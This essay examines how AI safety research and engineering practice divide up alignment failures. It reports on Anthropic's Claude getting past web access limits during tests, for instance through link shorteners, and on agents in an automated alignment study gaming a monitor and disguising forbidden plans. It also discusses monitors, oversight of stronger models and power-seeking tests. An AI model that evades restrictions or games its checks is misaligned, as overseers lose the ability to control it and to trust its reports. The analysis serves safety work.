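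Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and published an account. According to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), the company also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Refinery managers take similar steps after a leak, and they can do so without knowing why the pipe corroded. They close the line, tell the neighbours and the authorities, look for similar leaks, and write a report.

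Searching for similar cases after the summer's break-ins was hard. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, but the AI agent it used to find relevant transcripts missed some. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found the missing set in August while preparing material for METR, and it contained another break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. A person reading one a minute would need more than 17 years without a break. The search found no other case as severe.

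AI made the larger search possible, but the mistakes were ordinary. A complete record of which tests had been connected to the internet would probably have exposed the January case sooner. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the original connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. People experienced in handing over dangerous equipment between contractors might have prevented it.

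After the summer incidents, Anthropic also built a classifier to detect when a model probes its test environment or unexpectedly gets online. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a protective device like the furnace's shut-off valve, and engineers can test it without determining why the model acted as it did.

Finding out why Claude works around restrictions requires research. It may treat a restriction as just another obstacle because training rewarded it for finishing tasks. It may fail to recognise that a person intended the restriction. Or it may think that nothing in a test is real. Each explanation suggests a different remedy: changing the training, labelling restrictions more clearly, or making tests more realistic.

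Anthropic tested the last explanation on one of the summer's cases by editing a transcript to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. It found that the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and attacked anyway, so a mistaken belief that it was in a simulation can't fully explain that case. However, one transcript is little evidence of how often the same thing would happen elsewhere, and no evidence about the link-shortening services.

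Engineers could manage without knowing why the model gets around its limits if they could leave its web access off. But an agent is much less useful without the web, so somebody will want to restore access. Engineers can block link shorteners quickly, but if the model treats every limit as an obstacle, it may find some other page that fetches pages for it, and the list of blocked services will always be slightly out of date. They can contain this behaviour for a while, and understanding its cause would show them how long the containment is likely to last.

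### Failures that researchers can already measure

Some alignment failures are familiar enough to have public benchmarks. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten of them, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and following instructions hidden in a document. The agents worked on improving small models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

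For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it and submitted its code to a monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score, which all five could see. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or look at the test questions.

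Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect result. They combined the results from three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 60 per cent but a geometric mean of zero. An agent therefore couldn't win by specialising in the easiest benchmark.

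The best methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Running five agents for the full 48 hours cost about $960 in model use, enough to pay a human researcher for six to seven hours at the study's rates.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety, covering seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic gives the example of deception, where the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average and the proposals of six human researchers closed an average of 20 per cent. But the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. The humans had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents'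 result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct comparison. A fairer test would also give the humans 150 attempts, though they would need much longer.

Starting the agents from a human idea made no measurable difference to how well they did in a comparison of 30 runs with one and 30 without.

The methods that made the models safer may also have made them worse at following instructions. All ten improved models scored lower than before on a test of this ability, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. The study rejected a method only if the drop was large enough to be confident it was real, roughly 11 to 13 points, so a moderate decline would pass. The study also didn't test whether the safety gains survive further training on other tasks, which every commercial model undergoes.

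A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent reran the same method to get a better score. In others, agents copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying hard to hide the cheating.

This work resembles Durand and Lesley's propeller tests more than a search for new theory. The agents had a number to improve and changed one thing after another until it improved. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used the same published technique. Once a failure has a good benchmark, reducing it becomes close to engineering, and a company could do it routinely before each release.

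Benchmarks exist only for failures that somebody has already noticed, and the ones in the study averaged only about 200 test examples. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 conversations, a benchmark of that size has about a 2 per cent chance of detecting it. Some failures may also appear only after an agent has worked for days, and half-hour experiments won't find those.

### Choosing what to work on

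Even if agents can try 150 methods in two days, somebody still has to decide which failures deserve the effort. AI systems seem much worse at this. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose one safety research proposal from each of 92 pairs and compared the choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for humans.

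Sixty per cent of 92 pairs is about 55. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at least 55 right about 4 per cent of the time, and the best of several models is more likely than that to reach 55 by luck. So it isn't certain that the models had any skill. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With so few pairs, a score slightly below chance is probably noise, not evidence that models are getting worse. But models had become much better at mathematics and programming during those months, and the rerun shows no sign of similar progress in judging safety research.

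The humans didn't do especially well either. If experts agree only about three times in four, some of the labels are probably wrong, and a model could be marked wrong for a correct answer. The test also measures agreement about proposals before anyone has done the research. Showing that the preferred proposals led to better results would take years.

These results fit what employers told MATS, that research taste is the hardest skill to find. Practice has a similar shortage. Anthropic had an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, look for security flaws in 281 open-source projects, and it produced 23,019 candidates. By 22 May 2026, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, and 97 fixes had reached the projects, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. If the rest were as accurate, about 19,000 more real flaws had yet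 to be reviewed. Anthropic blamed a shortage of people to check the work.

Automation is making human judgement scarce in both research and practice, at least for now. Researchers have to decide what is worth measuring, and practitioners have to decide which flaw to fix first and which property needs a proof. These are different skills, so a company that hires for one may not get the other. Much of the human checking may be temporary. People don't have to read a machine-checked proof, and if bug reports came with equally reliable evidence, the queue of reports awaiting review would shrink quickly.

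Even if models became better judges than people, a practitioner would still have to accept the residual risk and answer for it afterwards. A model can recommend running a furnace, but an official can't discipline the model or revoke its licence if the furnace explodes.

### Systems more capable than their overseers

All four conditions fail for an AI that is more capable than its overseers, for the same reasons they fail for Byrnes's AI that runs a company. Testing has a further problem, because people may be unable to tell whether the model's answers are right. A benchmark for deception works because somebody knows the right answers, but if a model proposes a design for its successor and says it is safe, there may be nobody who knows whether that is true.

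Slightly weaker models might be able to oversee stronger ones. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model, before most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet's best solution closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit of behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus. This is encouraging, but the two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index of capability. Sonnet also spent those 60 hours trying to improve its score on that same audit, so the result is weak evidence about failures the audit doesn't cover.

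*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could lead people to believe that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if none of the agents doing the research is trying to deceive them. The agents' errors would be hard to spot in work that people can't easily judge. The agents would also tend to make the same errors, because they share training and assumptions, so a safety case could cite hundreds of studies that were all wrong for the same reason. A safety engineer would treat those studies as one source of evidence.

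Before practice could take over, research would have to deliver something like the following:

1. **A specification that people can check.** Two independent assessors who examine the same model's aims should reach the same verdict.
2. **Limits on where test results apply.** Engineers need to know which changes in circumstances alter a model's behaviour, as the car's engineers know that rain matters and the colour of the paint doesn't.
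3. **Predictions that come true.** A team should be able to state in advance how often a model will misbehave in an unfamiliar setting, and be right repeatedly.
4. **Tests that work on a capable model.** The results have to mean something even if the model knows it is being tested and people can't mark its answers.

Practice might not need all four. Steamboat inspectors had only the last, the water-pressure test, which used water in place of steam. An equally good test for AI would let inspectors start without a theory. It would have to safely put a model under more strain than it will meet in use, for instance by offering it a better opportunity to seize power than it will ever have in reality. Unlike a boiler, though, a capable model may well notice that the opportunity is fake.

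Engineers can already limit what an advanced AI system can reach, record what it does and require a person's approval for irreversible actions. But they can't say how much risk remains without knowing how hard the system will try to defeat those protections. Until research can establish that, a safety case for the system would lack a central part of its argument.

### Whether the division is stable

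A critic could object that these categories keep changing, because practice keeps finding problems that research then studies. Anthropic ran its experiment with the edited transcript because a contractor's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic similarly argues that concrete cases, such as its case studies of agents that altered records or hid a change to code, let others measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. In aviation, too, autopilots that met their specifications still surprised pilots, and it took human factors researchers to explain that crews often misunderstood which mode the autopilot was in.

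Tasks also move from research to practice. Proving that a software library is free of crashes was a research project until recently, and work on deception in small models became routine once researchers had built benchmarks for it.

The objection is right that the table describes the end of 2026 and will go out of date, but the distinction is still useful. Someone who finds an agent evading its restrictions has to decide that day whether to cut its access, and can't wait three months for an experiment. The objection is also a reason not to keep the two groups apart, because a researcher who never sees incident reports will miss the best source of new questions.

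It is harder to tell which kind of failure has occurred. An agent that uses a link shortener may have found a harmless shortcut, or it may be showing an early form of behaviour that would make a more capable system dangerous, and the two could look identical in a log. One practical rule is to contain every failure immediately, fix it with ordinary engineering, and hand it to researchers if it recurs. By that rule, Waymo's trouble with construction zones became a research problem in November, when its cars drove into another closure after the company had corrected the fault.
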